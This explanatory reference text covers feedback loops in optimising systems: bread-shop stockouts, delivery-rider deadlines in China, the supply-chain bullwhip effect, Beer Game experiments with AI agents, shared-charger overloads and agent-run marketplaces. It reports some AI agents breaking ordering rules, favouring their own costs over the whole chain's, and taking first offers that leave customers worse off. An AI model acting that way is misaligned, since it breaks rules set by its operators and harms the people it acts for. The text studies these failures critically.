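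If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on these outcomes alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

If the loss also changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. A stable model is therefore nearly the best available when its predictions barely affect the data.

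The bread shop just misses the convergence condition. Below 80 loaves, recorded sales equal the forecast, so ε is 1, and for squared error γ/β is also 1. As a result, every forecast from 0 to 80 is stable. All of them are also optimal in the theory's sense, because their error against recorded sales is zero, but that error doesn't count the customers who found no bread.

Better retraining methods do not remove that difficulty. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems. This is useful if the stable point is a good one, but the shop gains little from reaching 80 loaves more reliably.

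### Delivery times in China

China's two big food-delivery platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, may have had a similar loop, with riders' speed in place of sales. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, based on a six-month investigation (English translation by Chuang, 2020). It argues that riders break traffic laws to arrive on time because the platforms penalise lateness, and that the platforms' software then learns from those faster trips and sets shorter deadlines.

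The first part of this is well supported. Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years, told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. According to the article, average delivery times across the industry fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019. (Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'* gives the same fall but dates it from 2017.) A part-time rider who was even a minute late lost half the fee. One rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved him five minutes on each delivery. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

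Academic fieldwork describes similar pressure. Chan, in *Hunger for profit*, used observation and interviews to study couriers in China, and found that data-driven surveillance and customer feedback push them to work harder. Sun (2019), in *Your order, their labor*, found that couriers developed "organic algorithms" of their own to manage the platforms' systems and sometimes to subvert them. Both studies describe the couriers' work rather than the platforms' code, so they support the claim that deadlines affect couriers' behaviour, but not the claim that this behaviour affects later deadlines.

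The evidence for that second link is mostly indirect. BestHub's *Advances in Machine Learning for Real‑Time Delivery at Meituan*, a third-party summary, describes how Meituan cleans and combines riders' location records to predict arrival times. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), a commentary, calls the resulting plan an "ideal" or "optimistic" value derived from historical data. The software therefore probably learned from past trips, but that does not establish how much those trips shortened the deadlines. The companies refused to discuss the matter when Renwu approached their algorithm teams, and one Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret.

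If the software did learn from these records, some would have misled it. A trip against the traffic looks the same as a fast legal one unless the software checks for violations. Some riders also marked orders as delivered while still waiting for a lift, despite the risk of a 500-yuan fine. A model trained on those entries could learn delivery times that nobody had achieved.

People at Meituan may instead have shortened the deadlines deliberately. Jin recalled three separate "speed up" notices from the company between 2016 and 2019, which suggests this. A drop from 60 minutes to 45 also looks more like a decision than the gradual drift of a retrained model. If so, the shorter deadlines were planned, although the company may not have planned the accidents.

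The other explanation is greater efficiency, since better matching of riders to orders can shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* credits a dispatch system with cutting average delivery times by 20.96% and the distance travelled per order by 23.77%. Meituan introduced that system in 2019, too late to explain the cuts that Jin described, but its engineers had already reported in 2017 that four riders could do the work of five. Deliberate cuts, better dispatching and learning from hurried trips may all have contributed, but the public evidence does not show how much each did.

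The platforms replied within days. Ele.me said it would let customers grant a rider five or ten extra minutes, and would stop punishing late deliveries by riders with good records. Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer. One commenter quoted by Sixth Tone predicted that riders would use the extra minutes to take more orders. A fixed buffer also has a problem if the loop exists, because it is added to the estimate, and if the estimate keeps falling as riders hurry, the fall will eventually cancel out the eight minutes.

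Meituan disclosed more about how it sets delivery times in September 2021, after seven Chinese government agencies had urged platforms to relax their deadlines. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that the company calculates four estimates of each order's delivery time and uses the longest. A machine learning model produces one of them from the order's details and local supply and demand. The other three are "protection times", based on conditions in the city, the usual length of each stage of a delivery, and distance.

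Meituan sets the deadline by the longest of four estimates, which limits any feedback loop because the learned estimate cannot lower the deadline below any of the other three. But the estimate based on the usual length of each stage may also fall if riders hurry. The distance-based estimate should be safer, provided Meituan does not calculate its minutes per kilometre from the same hurried trips.

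### Ways to break the loop

A retailer can try to estimate the demand its records missed. *InvEvolve* (2026), a study that uses language models to develop inventory policies, does this with real shop data before testing its policies. It flags a day as possibly censored if a product sold unusually little, or sold nothing when it would normally have sold well. It then reconstructs the missing demand, which reduces the downward bias.

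That rule would miss the bread shop's problem, because the days when the shop sells out are its best days for sales and would not look suspicious. Knowing what time the bread ran out would help more. If 85 loaves were gone by two o'clock, the software could extend the morning's rate of sales into the afternoon. This assumes that afternoon customers buy at a similar rate, which the shop cannot check from its sales record because there was no bread left to buy. If the estimate is too high, the shop throws bread away. Researchers can compare such methods on *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset of fresh-food sales with the stockouts marked.

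Mathematical guarantees for learning from censored sales may not apply to this loop either. The model in *Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) excludes sales records in which stock levels adapt freely to earlier demand. The bread shop's records are of this kind, because each day's stock depends on earlier sales.

Another remedy is to stock more than the forecast on purpose, to see how much customers would buy. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that favours higher stock, which generates observations that a cautious system would never collect. The paper proves that the algorithm's *regret*, its extra cost compared with the best policy of the kind considered, is close to the lowest achievable. This result concerns total cost over time, so it does not mean that each day's extra stock pays for itself.

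The bread shop has to stock about 29% more than the forecast to cover every busy day and stop the forecast from falling. It would then throw away 57 loaves every second day. A short trial wastes less bread. Suppose the forecast has fallen to 80, and the shop stocks 120 loaves a day for a quiet day and then a busy day. It wastes 40 loaves on the first day and sells 40 extra on the second, and the forecast rises to 100. If the shop then goes back to its old rule, the forecast falls again as before, so it has to repeat the trial from time to time or change how it uses data from sold-out days.

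A delivery platform could run a similar trial by giving a random sample of orders longer deadlines and recording how long riders take when they aren't rushed. Customers in the sample might wait longer, and some might switch to a rival. The platform would also have to stop riders from filling the extra time with more orders, or the recorded times would reflect their workload as well as a safe riding speed.

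The third option is to use data that the system's decisions do not limit. *Online Pricing and Allocation with Demand Learning and Fulfillment Cost* (2025) lists preorders, requests for quotes, orders between businesses and the demand logs of online marketplaces, all of which record what customers want before anyone tries to supply it. Its method needs such records, and it does not model ordinary shops, where stockouts hide unserved demand. A bread shop could take preorders, but customers who plan ahead may want different things from those who walk in during the afternoon. An airline would need to know which passengers on cheap tickets would have paid more, and might have to withhold cheap tickets on some flights to find out.

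For delivery times, the equivalent would be test rides at legal speeds, with normal waits at restaurants and lifts. The platform would have to pay for these rides and repeat them as roads and buildings changed. It would probably also have to quote customers longer delivery times than a competitor that still based its estimates on its riders' hurried trips.

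## How small ordering errors grow along a supply chain

The bread shop used its sales in its own next forecast, and the bakery that supplies it uses the shop's orders in a forecast too. The bakery doesn't see the shop's customers, so it buys flour and plans shifts based on how many loaves the shop orders each day. If the shop's orders vary more than its sales, the bakery has to cope with swings that no customer caused, and the mill that supplies the bakery may have to cope with larger ones. This growth in the variability of orders at each stage of the supply chain further from the customer is called the bullwhip effect.

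Jay Forrester of MIT described the pattern in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. Executives at Procter & Gamble later named it the bullwhip effect after examining orders for Pampers nappies. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that retail sales of Pampers fluctuated only moderately, while distributors' orders varied so much that they surprised the executives.

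### How a careful retailer makes orders swing

Ordinary business habits can produce the effect even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, lists five causes, drawing on the work of Lee and colleagues. One is ordering in batches. A shop that sells ten cases a day but orders fifty at a time sends its supplier one large order every five days and nothing in between. Price promotions have a similar result because buyers stock up while the price is low and then stop buying. Buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need because they think the supplier will ration goods by order size. The remaining causes are forecasting and lead times, which work together.

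Suppose a retailer sells 100 cases a day. Its forecast is the average of the last five days' sales, and it keeps enough stock, on the shelf or on the way, to cover two days of forecast sales. One day it sells 110 cases. The forecast rises to 102, so the stock target rises from 200 to 204. The retailer therefore orders 114 cases, 110 to replace what it sold and four to reach the new target.

If the wholesaler uses the same rule, it treats the 114 cases as its own demand and orders about 120. The distributor then orders about 127, and the factory makes about 138. A 10% rise in one day's sales leads to a 38% rise in production. When the busy day drops out of the five-day average, the retailer orders only 96 cases, and that dip also grows along the chain.

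Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, turned this into a general formula. Write D for a day's demand, q for the retailer's order, p for the number of days in the average, and L for the number of days of demand that the stock target covers. Apart from any adjustment to safety stock, the order is

q = (1 + L/p) × (latest demand) − (L/p) × (the demand that has just left the average).

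In the example, the two multipliers are 1.4 and 0.4. If demand on one day is independent of demand on another, the variance of the order (its average squared distance from its mean) is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the two squares. That gives the result of Chen and colleagues:

Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so orders have at least 2.12 times the variance of sales. The result is a lower bound because a retailer that also recalculates its safety stock every day adds further variation.

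Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare define L as the lead time plus one. An order that leaves at the end of Monday and arrives at the start of Wednesday has a lead time of one day, so L = 2. If two full days passed between dispatch and arrival, L would be 3 and the bound would rise to 2.92.

When four companies in a row each see only the orders they receive, their multipliers compound to at least 2.12⁴, or about 20. The swings in the example are larger because each company's orders first jump and later dip, and the next company reacts to both. Applying the rule to all four companies in turn gives a combined multiplier of about 38.

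Now suppose the retailer shares its sales figures and every company forecasts from them. The bound then uses the sum of the four values of L, which is 8, and equals 1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.32. Sharing data more than halves the variance, but much of it remains because each company still changes its stock target whenever the shared forecast changes.

Averaging demand over a longer period also helps. With L = 2 and a 20-day average, the bound for one company is only 1.22, but the forecast then takes weeks to catch up with a lasting change in demand. Chen and colleagues point out that a retailer that never changed its target would pass on its customers' demand exactly, with no bullwhip effect. However, such a retailer would keep running out of stock if demand rose permanently.

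In the formula, the retailer can also return unwanted goods free of charge, which few suppliers would allow. Simulations by Chen and colleagues suggested that this makes little difference. The increase in variance is smaller when demand tends to stay high after a high day, or low after a low one.

### The Beer Game

People often do worse than the formula. The best-known test of this is the Beer Distribution Game, or Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers want, and the players cannot talk to each other.

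In a common version of the beer distribution game, each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case of backlog costs $1.00 a week. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The players work together to keep the total cost low.

Many players forget about beer that is already on its way. A wholesaler that is ten cases short orders ten extra. A week later nothing has arrived, so it orders ten more, and it does the same the week after. Thirty extra cases then arrive for a shortage of ten. In a 1989 study of the game, John Sterman traced much of the swing in orders to this habit, which researchers call underweighting the supply line. In later experiments, the swings persisted even without the usual business causes, such as batching and promotions.

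### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents. Each week, each agent receives a short text describing the costs, the delays, its stock and backlog, the order it has just received, and its own last order and delivery. It replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with the same demand, instructions and rules, so any difference between runs had to come from the agents.

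These were the total costs of the 25-week game for agents without any extra help:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The worst runs of GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick cost more than twice their average. (The paper's text puts the top of the range in the last column at 45%, but its own table gives 52%.)

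The paper compares the agents with eleven student teams at Georgia Tech, whose costs averaged $3,207 in a 20-week game. GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142, a third less, and Qwen-3 4B averaged $728, or 77% less. With a spending cap and live sales data, Qwen-3 4B's costs fell to $652, the basis for the paper's headline claim that agents cut costs by up to 80%. However, the table with these figures identifies the model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, not Qwen-3 4B.

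A few teams did very badly, so the students' average makes the typical team look worse than it was. The median team of the eleven spent $1,735, less than the average for GPT-5 mini or for Llama 4 Maverick ($2,080). The students' average already excludes a twelfth team that spent $208,920. Qwen-3 4B does well against both the students' average and their median, since only one of the eleven teams beat its average.

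Spending also varied widely among student teams. In the 25-week game, the six teams whose results counted spent between $1,582.50 and $14,755. (The paper gives their average as $6,739, but the listed figures average $6,239.) The lowest-spending team spent almost exactly as much as Qwen-3 4B did on average.

A wide spread is therefore not unique to AI. But the students' figures come from different people, while each row of the agents' figures comes from repeated runs of one system. A company can identify a good planning team and keep it, but a good run of an AI agent doesn't make the next run any less likely to go badly.

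The choice of model affected cost the most. GPT-4o mini, an older model, averaged $7,093 in the 20-week game, more than twice the students' average. Its costs were consistently high, with the smallest relative spread of any model, 13%. Llama 3.3 70B averaged $11,743. Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

### Agent bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders in different weeks of one run. Long and colleagues wanted to know how much orders in the same week differ between runs. Write q(k, t, r) for the order that echelon k places in week t of run r. The variance across runs is

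σ²(k, t) = Var over r of q(k, t, r).

*Agent bullwhip* is the growth of this variance along the chain, so that σ²(k, t) > σ²(k − 1, t), or over time, so that σ²(k, t + 1) > σ²(k, t).

In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed noticeably, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also varied more between runs as the game went on. If the distributor orders eight cases in one run and twelve in another, it has different amounts of stock a few weeks later. From then on, the agent is responding to a different situation in each run, even though customers have bought the same amount of beer.

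The researchers then held customer demand at four cases every week. An agent that worked this out could have ordered four cases a week. Orders still varied between runs, slightly near the retailer and more strongly upstream and in later weeks. Since demand was constant, changes in demand cannot have caused this variation.

Long and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If D is now the whole sequence of customer demand, then

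Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

The first term, the demand-driven part, measures how much an echelon's average order changes when customer demand changes. The second, the decision-driven part, measures how much orders differ between runs with the same demand. As an invented example, suppose two patterns of demand are equally likely. The factory's order in week 15 averages 10 cases under one pattern and 14 under the other, with a variance of 9 across runs under each. The demand-driven part is 4, because each average is two cases from the overall mean of 12. The decision-driven part is 9, and it would still be 9 if demand were forecast perfectly.

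The researchers analysed how the decision-driven part grows in a simplified chain where each company orders up to a target. The target is a multiple θ of the forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². An error that raises this week's target by five cases adds five to this week's order. Next week those five cases are already on the way, so the order falls by five. Each error therefore changes two orders, and the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² even if demand never changes.

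The next company multiplies that variance by at least Γ and adds its own 2σ². After k companies, the variance is at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.1, Γ is about 1.7, and the variance at the fourth company is at least 21σ², around ten times the retailer's. If forecasts hardly respond to new orders, and Γ is close to 1, the errors still add up, and the variance at the fourth company is about 8σ².

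The simplified chain explains why an error that looks trivial at the retailer can matter a great deal at the factory. Real agents don't follow this formula, however, and Long and colleagues do not claim that they do. The chain also treats errors as independent, whereas four copies of one model may well make the same mistake in the same week.

### What made the agents steadier, and what did not

The simplest remedy was a spending cap. Each agent could order only what its fixed budget covered, which stopped the very large orders that agents placed when they ran out of stock. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. For Llama 4 Maverick, the spread between runs fell from 46% of the average to 37%.

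In the longer game, where bad orders have more time to do damage, the cap helped Qwen-3 4B much more. Its average cost fell by 22%, its highest cost by 45%, and its spread from 26% to 12%. But the researchers set the cap at twice total customer demand, a figure they knew because they had written the demand themselves. A company would have to guess it, and Long and colleagues warn that a tight cap can stop an agent from responding to a real surge. (How companies set such guardrails in practice is a later subject.)

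Sharing information had mixed results. A central program that sent every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility raised GPT-4o mini's saving to 69%, but the newer models did worse with this than with the current week's figure alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

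The researchers also tried changing the goal from "minimize total costs" to minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini. Among newer models, it raised the average cost of GPT-5 mini from $2,142 to $2,620 and that of Qwen-3 4B from $728 to $1,236, but lowered the cost of Llama 4 Maverick, although the researchers describe the effect on newer models as negligible. An operator could easily make such a change without testing it.

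A language model picks its words partly at random, so a common way to steady its answers is majority voting, which means asking the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 answers and then with 100, but orders still varied widely between runs and extreme orders still occurred. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

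They conclude that the agents lack a stable rule for ordering, so more answers repeat the same poor reasoning. Close votes may also contribute. Suppose an agent with a large backlog chooses to order eight cases in 55% of its answers and twenty in the other 45%. A vote among 100 answers still produces an order for twenty about one time in six, and the runs in which that happens then diverge from the others.

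The most effective remedy was further training by reinforcement learning, the same general method that Alibaba's team used for its programming agent. Qwen-3 4B played batches of complete games against randomly generated demand. For every order, a program added up the costs that followed until the end of the game. It compared that total with the totals for the same role in the same week of the other games in the batch:

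advantage = (reward − average reward in the batch) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch.

The reward is the negative of the cost, so an order that led to lower costs than usual has a positive advantage. Training then makes similar orders more likely.

After this training, the average cost of the 25-week game fell from $1,585 to $952, the highest from $2,847 to $1,353, and the spread from 26% to 13%. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week of the 30 runs. The agents were trained on demand that varied randomly around a steady average and tested on the standard jump in demand from four to eight cases a week, so they had not simply memorised the test. Adding a spending cap to the trained model improved the results only slightly more.

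The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the four roles, using only that role's own costs. The resulting team had higher costs than the untrained model, with or without a cap.

Long and colleagues present this as a contrast between training on system-wide costs and training on local ones, but their experiments do not isolate that difference. They tried both types of reward in the successful training, and the version that worked best, which produced the main results, also rewarded each agent for its own costs. The successful training clearly differed in using the experience of all four roles to train a single model. A model trained only as a wholesaler may never learn how a distributor reacts to its orders. Shared experience may therefore matter more than a shared goal. Independent companies would still face a problem, because they would have to pool their records to train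 such a model.

### Goods in transit and stronger models

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar experiment with more capable models. They tested two basic models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two that reason at greater length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases a week. They ran each line-up 32 times, with each run covering 20 weeks. They report that order variance increased by 74% to 82% in single-model teams, and that the stronger models did no better on this measure than the basic ones.

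One reason may be that the agents gave too little weight to goods in transit. A case due to arrive next week should reduce an agent's order by as much as a case already in the warehouse, but Jiang and colleagues estimated from the agents' orders that it reduced them by less in every line-up tested. Sterman found the same mistake in people. By contrast, a simple formula that subtracts incoming goods from its stock target produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

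That result makes the comparison with students less useful. A company deciding whether to replace its replenishment software with an AI agent would want to know whether the agent beats the formula, not whether it beats undergraduates.

As in the Georgia Tech data, extreme results raised the human average far above the median. One group of human teams, from an earlier study, had an average order variance of 8,434 but a median of about 20. The AI teams' averages were 58 or less, and their medians ranged from 12 to 23. The typical human team ordered about as steadily as the typical AI team, but the AI teams had much lower averages because none of them ordered extremely erratically.

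When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to just one company in a chain of weaker ones (the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer), that company's own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose above its original level. They attribute this partly to the agents' self-interest, though the set-up made self-interested behaviour likely because each agent's aim was to minimise its own costs. The result is still a useful warning for a company that upgrades its ordering software without considering the effect on its suppliers. Upgrading all four agents did lower the total, from $751 to $487 for the DeepSeek models.

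Jiang and colleagues also found that sharing data on stock and backlogs made orders steadier in every line-up, whereas Long and colleagues had found that similar data did little good. The two experiments used different models and patterns of demand, which may explain the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues' instructions may be another reason. They asked agents with shared data to make "globally optimal decisions", while the other agents had to decide from their local situation alone. Because both the data and the goal changed, we can't tell which of them helped. Agents with shared data still underweighted goods in transit.

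### The "collaboration paradox"

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026), a third study, has a more dramatic result but much weaker evidence. Dhar simulated a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer over 150 days. In the cooperative version, the manufacturer ordered on behalf of the whole chain and the retailer stopped placing orders. This follows vendor-managed inventory, a real practice in which a supplier decides how much stock its customer receives. The manufacturer's warehouse filled up, the retailer's shelves emptied, and the chain often met less than 5% of customer demand. Dhar calls this a paradox because agents designed to cooperate did worse than a system with no AI.

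The hoarding happened because the program had no step for sending stock from the manufacturer to the retailer. Dhar denies in his introduction that an implementation error caused the failure, but in his results section he blames "a flaw in its operational logic" and describes the early versions as implementation failures. By the test in the first part of this reference, the hoarding was a software fault and not an agent's decision, because a correct program would have shipped the goods.

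The comparison is also weak. The system without AI met only about 11% of demand, although customers wanted a fairly steady ten units a day, so its fixed stock target was probably much too low.

After Dhar added the missing step and new stock targets, the chain met all demand in a further test. There, the system searched a small collection of documents for ways to handle a transport delay. A language model would normally have written the plan, but a fixed function extracted ready-made settings from the documents instead. Fixed rules also rated the plans in place of an expert panel. The study is a reasonable lesson in checking how goods move through a program, but it shows almost nothing about how real AI agents behave when they cooperate.

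### From one product to a real supply chain

The experiments by Long and Jiang and their colleagues are better evidence, and together they reasonably support the claim that AI agents can run a simple chain at low average cost and still produce orders that nobody intended. The operator chooses the model, the instructions and the goal, but not the individual orders. In week 15, the factory might receive an order for ten cases in one run and fifty in another run of the same system. A real company would see only one run, so it could not tell from its records whether a costly season came from the market, a bad rule or bad luck unless it replayed the season in a simulation.

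It is harder to judge how often this would happen outside the game, which has one product, one company at each stage and a fixed delay. Real planners can telephone a supplier to ask why an order has doubled, which the game's players can't do, and many companies have contracts, minimum orders and credit limits that block an absurd purchase. Long and colleagues note that, in field research, even the ordinary bullwhip effect varies in size between operating environments. The models they tested are also old by now, and most were small. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes about goods in transit.

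Other simplifications make ordering errors less harmful in the game than in a real supply chain. The game lasts twenty-five weeks, so errors have less time to accumulate than they would over years. A real chain may have more than four stages and thousands of products that share lorries and warehouse space, so a mistaken order for one product can delay another. In the game, a wholesaler that orders too much beer raises costs but doesn't take beer from a rival, because the distributor has no other customer. If the distributor supplied two wholesalers from limited stock, one wholesaler's mistaken order could leave the other short.

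## When many systems compete for the same resource or customers

Unlike the distributor in the Beer Game, most real suppliers have several customers, and most customers can choose between several sellers. If separate optimising systems make those choices, the allocation depends on all of them, and each operator controls only part of it.

### Seven vans and two charging places

Seven companies each keep an electric van at a depot with two chargers. In each half-hourly round, each van's software decides whether to request a charger. A round with more than two requests is an *overload*, meaning that demand for a shared resource exceeds its capacity.

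Suppose each van asks with a probability of 2/7, independently of the others. On average, two vans ask, which matches the capacity. But the number varies, and three or more vans ask in about 32% of rounds.

Now suppose all seven companies buy the same software and feed it the same data, so either every van asks or none does. If they still ask in 2/7 of rounds, overload occurs in about 29% of them, slightly less often than before. But each overload now exceeds capacity by five vans, compared with an average of 1.4 when the vans decide independently. Over all rounds, the identical vans produce about three times as much excess demand. They also leave both places empty in the other 71% of rounds.

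A manager who counts overloads would see a small improvement, even though the risk of the depot's cable overheating would be much greater.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the effect of similar decisions. If N devices each ask with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of total demand A is

Var(A) = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

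The variance is about 1.4 for the independent vans (ρ = 0) and 10 for the identical vans (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the variance. Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation makes overload more likely. That is true when three devices share one place, where perfect correlation would raise the overload rate from 26% to 33%. With the seven vans, however, correlation makes overloads slightly rarer, though much larger.

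Software can also split the vans into opposing groups. Some programs might predict that the last round's demand will repeat, and others that it will reverse. Suppose the fleet settles into a group of three and a group of four that request places in alternate rounds. The table shows how often the depot would be overloaded. In the two middle columns, each van requests a place just often enough for average demand to match the number of places.

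| Charging places | Vans decide independently | All seven act as one | Opposing groups of three and four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 29% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% | 0% |

The depot needs at least four places, just over half the size of the fleet, to fit the larger group. Opposing groups never overload a depot with that many places or more, but they overload a smaller one more often than independent vans do. The same software could therefore be the best or the worst choice, depending on how many places the depot has.

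### Do more capable models share better?

The vans face a version of the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. Everyone wants to go to a bar, but only if it isn't crowded, and they all have to decide at the same time. If they all predict a quiet night, they all go, and the prediction is wrong. Mori and Johnson describe earlier research in which simple programs kept attendance close to capacity as long as their strategies were diverse. They also cite a 1999 study in which programs with more computing ability made poorer use of the resource.

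Mori and Johnson tested whether language models do any better. They ran 43 games, each with three or four AI agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. In each round, every agent chose whether to request a unit. It received the number of players, the capacity, the demand in the last five to ten rounds and its own results. The agents couldn't communicate.

An agent scored +1 if it asked and there was enough capacity, or if it held back during an overload. Otherwise it scored −1. An agent can therefore score well while the system fails. If the other agents cause an overload in 90% of rounds, an agent that never asks scores +1 in those rounds but receives no units. Three agents in the experiment went 100 rounds without receiving any units.

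Mori and Johnson conclude that "smarter AI-agents can behave dumber". In their main comparison, four agents competed for two units. The larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents that each tossed a fair coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

They suggest that similar reasoning made the agents ask at the same time, but this correlation can't be the whole explanation. Each overload takes at least three requests, so if the four agents made an average of two requests per round between them, overloads could occur in at most two-thirds of rounds. The larger models had overloads in 72.5% of rounds, so they must also have asked too often.

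Another part of the experiment supports this. Mori and Johnson gave three large-model agents the same personality and let them compete for one unit. Agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, agents told that patterns repeat in 81%, and agents told to do the opposite of others in 70%. Cautious agents did so in 25%, close to the 26% expected from agents that ask at random a third of the time. In all four groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three agents that ask independently 80% of the time would overload the system in about 90% of rounds, so optimism could produce the result without synchronised reasoning.

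The claim that larger models do worse has weaker support. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings also varied between the runs, and they report no confidence intervals. Two of their figures also can't both describe the same games. With four agents, an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from the four-player games in a group of 42 whose average was 20.6%. Nineteen agents with rates that high would put the group's average above 20.6% even if the other 23 had never taken part in an overload.

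The comparison with coin-tossing is also unfair to the agents. The coin was set to the right request rate, while the agents had to work one out, although they knew the two numbers they needed. More importantly, they were told to maximise their own scores, not to avoid overloads. If all four agents ask at random with the same probability, asking and holding back earn the same average score only when that probability is about 0.65. Selfish but sensible players would therefore cause overloads in about 57% of rounds, which is close to the smaller models' 53.8%.

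The paper's term "tribes" adds little. The researchers got these groups by setting a clustering program to find three, and the agents in a group never acted together. The experiment does show how much a sentence of instructions can matter. An operator who describes an agent as optimistic probably doesn't expect this to overload a shared charger.

Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model set the general policy, such as how often to ask, and leaving each decision to a random draw. This would suit the seven vans. Public rules for car chargers use a related idea, the randomised delay.

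### When buyers' agents take the first offer

Overload is easy to notice because a charger or cable fails. When agents compete on behalf of shoppers, the only effect may be that some sellers get fewer orders, which nobody has to report.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, examines this in a simulated market. Some agents represent customers who want particular dishes and features such as outdoor seating, and others represent restaurants. A customer's agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. A second version of the market replaces restaurants with building contractors.

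If an order contains everything the customer wanted, the customer's gain is the value of the order minus its price. If anything is missing, the value is zero and the customer loses what they paid. The researchers set the value of a complete order at twice the average price of its items and told each agent to find a suitable business at the lowest price.

The researchers tested whether a business's place in the search results mattered by listing three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the business listed third in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

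The order in which offers arrived had a far larger effect. Every model favoured the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 with contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first usually gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

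This does not prove that the agents would reject a better offer that came later. If the three offers were as alike as the businesses in the search test, a customer had nothing to gain by waiting. But other results suggest that taking the first offer can leave customers worse off. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrive first.

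The bias towards first offers rewards sellers for replying quickly, even if they charge more. Suppose one restaurant charges $12 and replies in one second, while another charges $10 for the same meal and replies in ten. If agents take the first offer 90% of the time, the more expensive restaurant gets nine times as many orders. The cheaper restaurant would gain more from faster software than from cutting its price to $9. A family restaurant whose owner answers messages between courses might lose most of its customers, even though none of them decided to avoid it.

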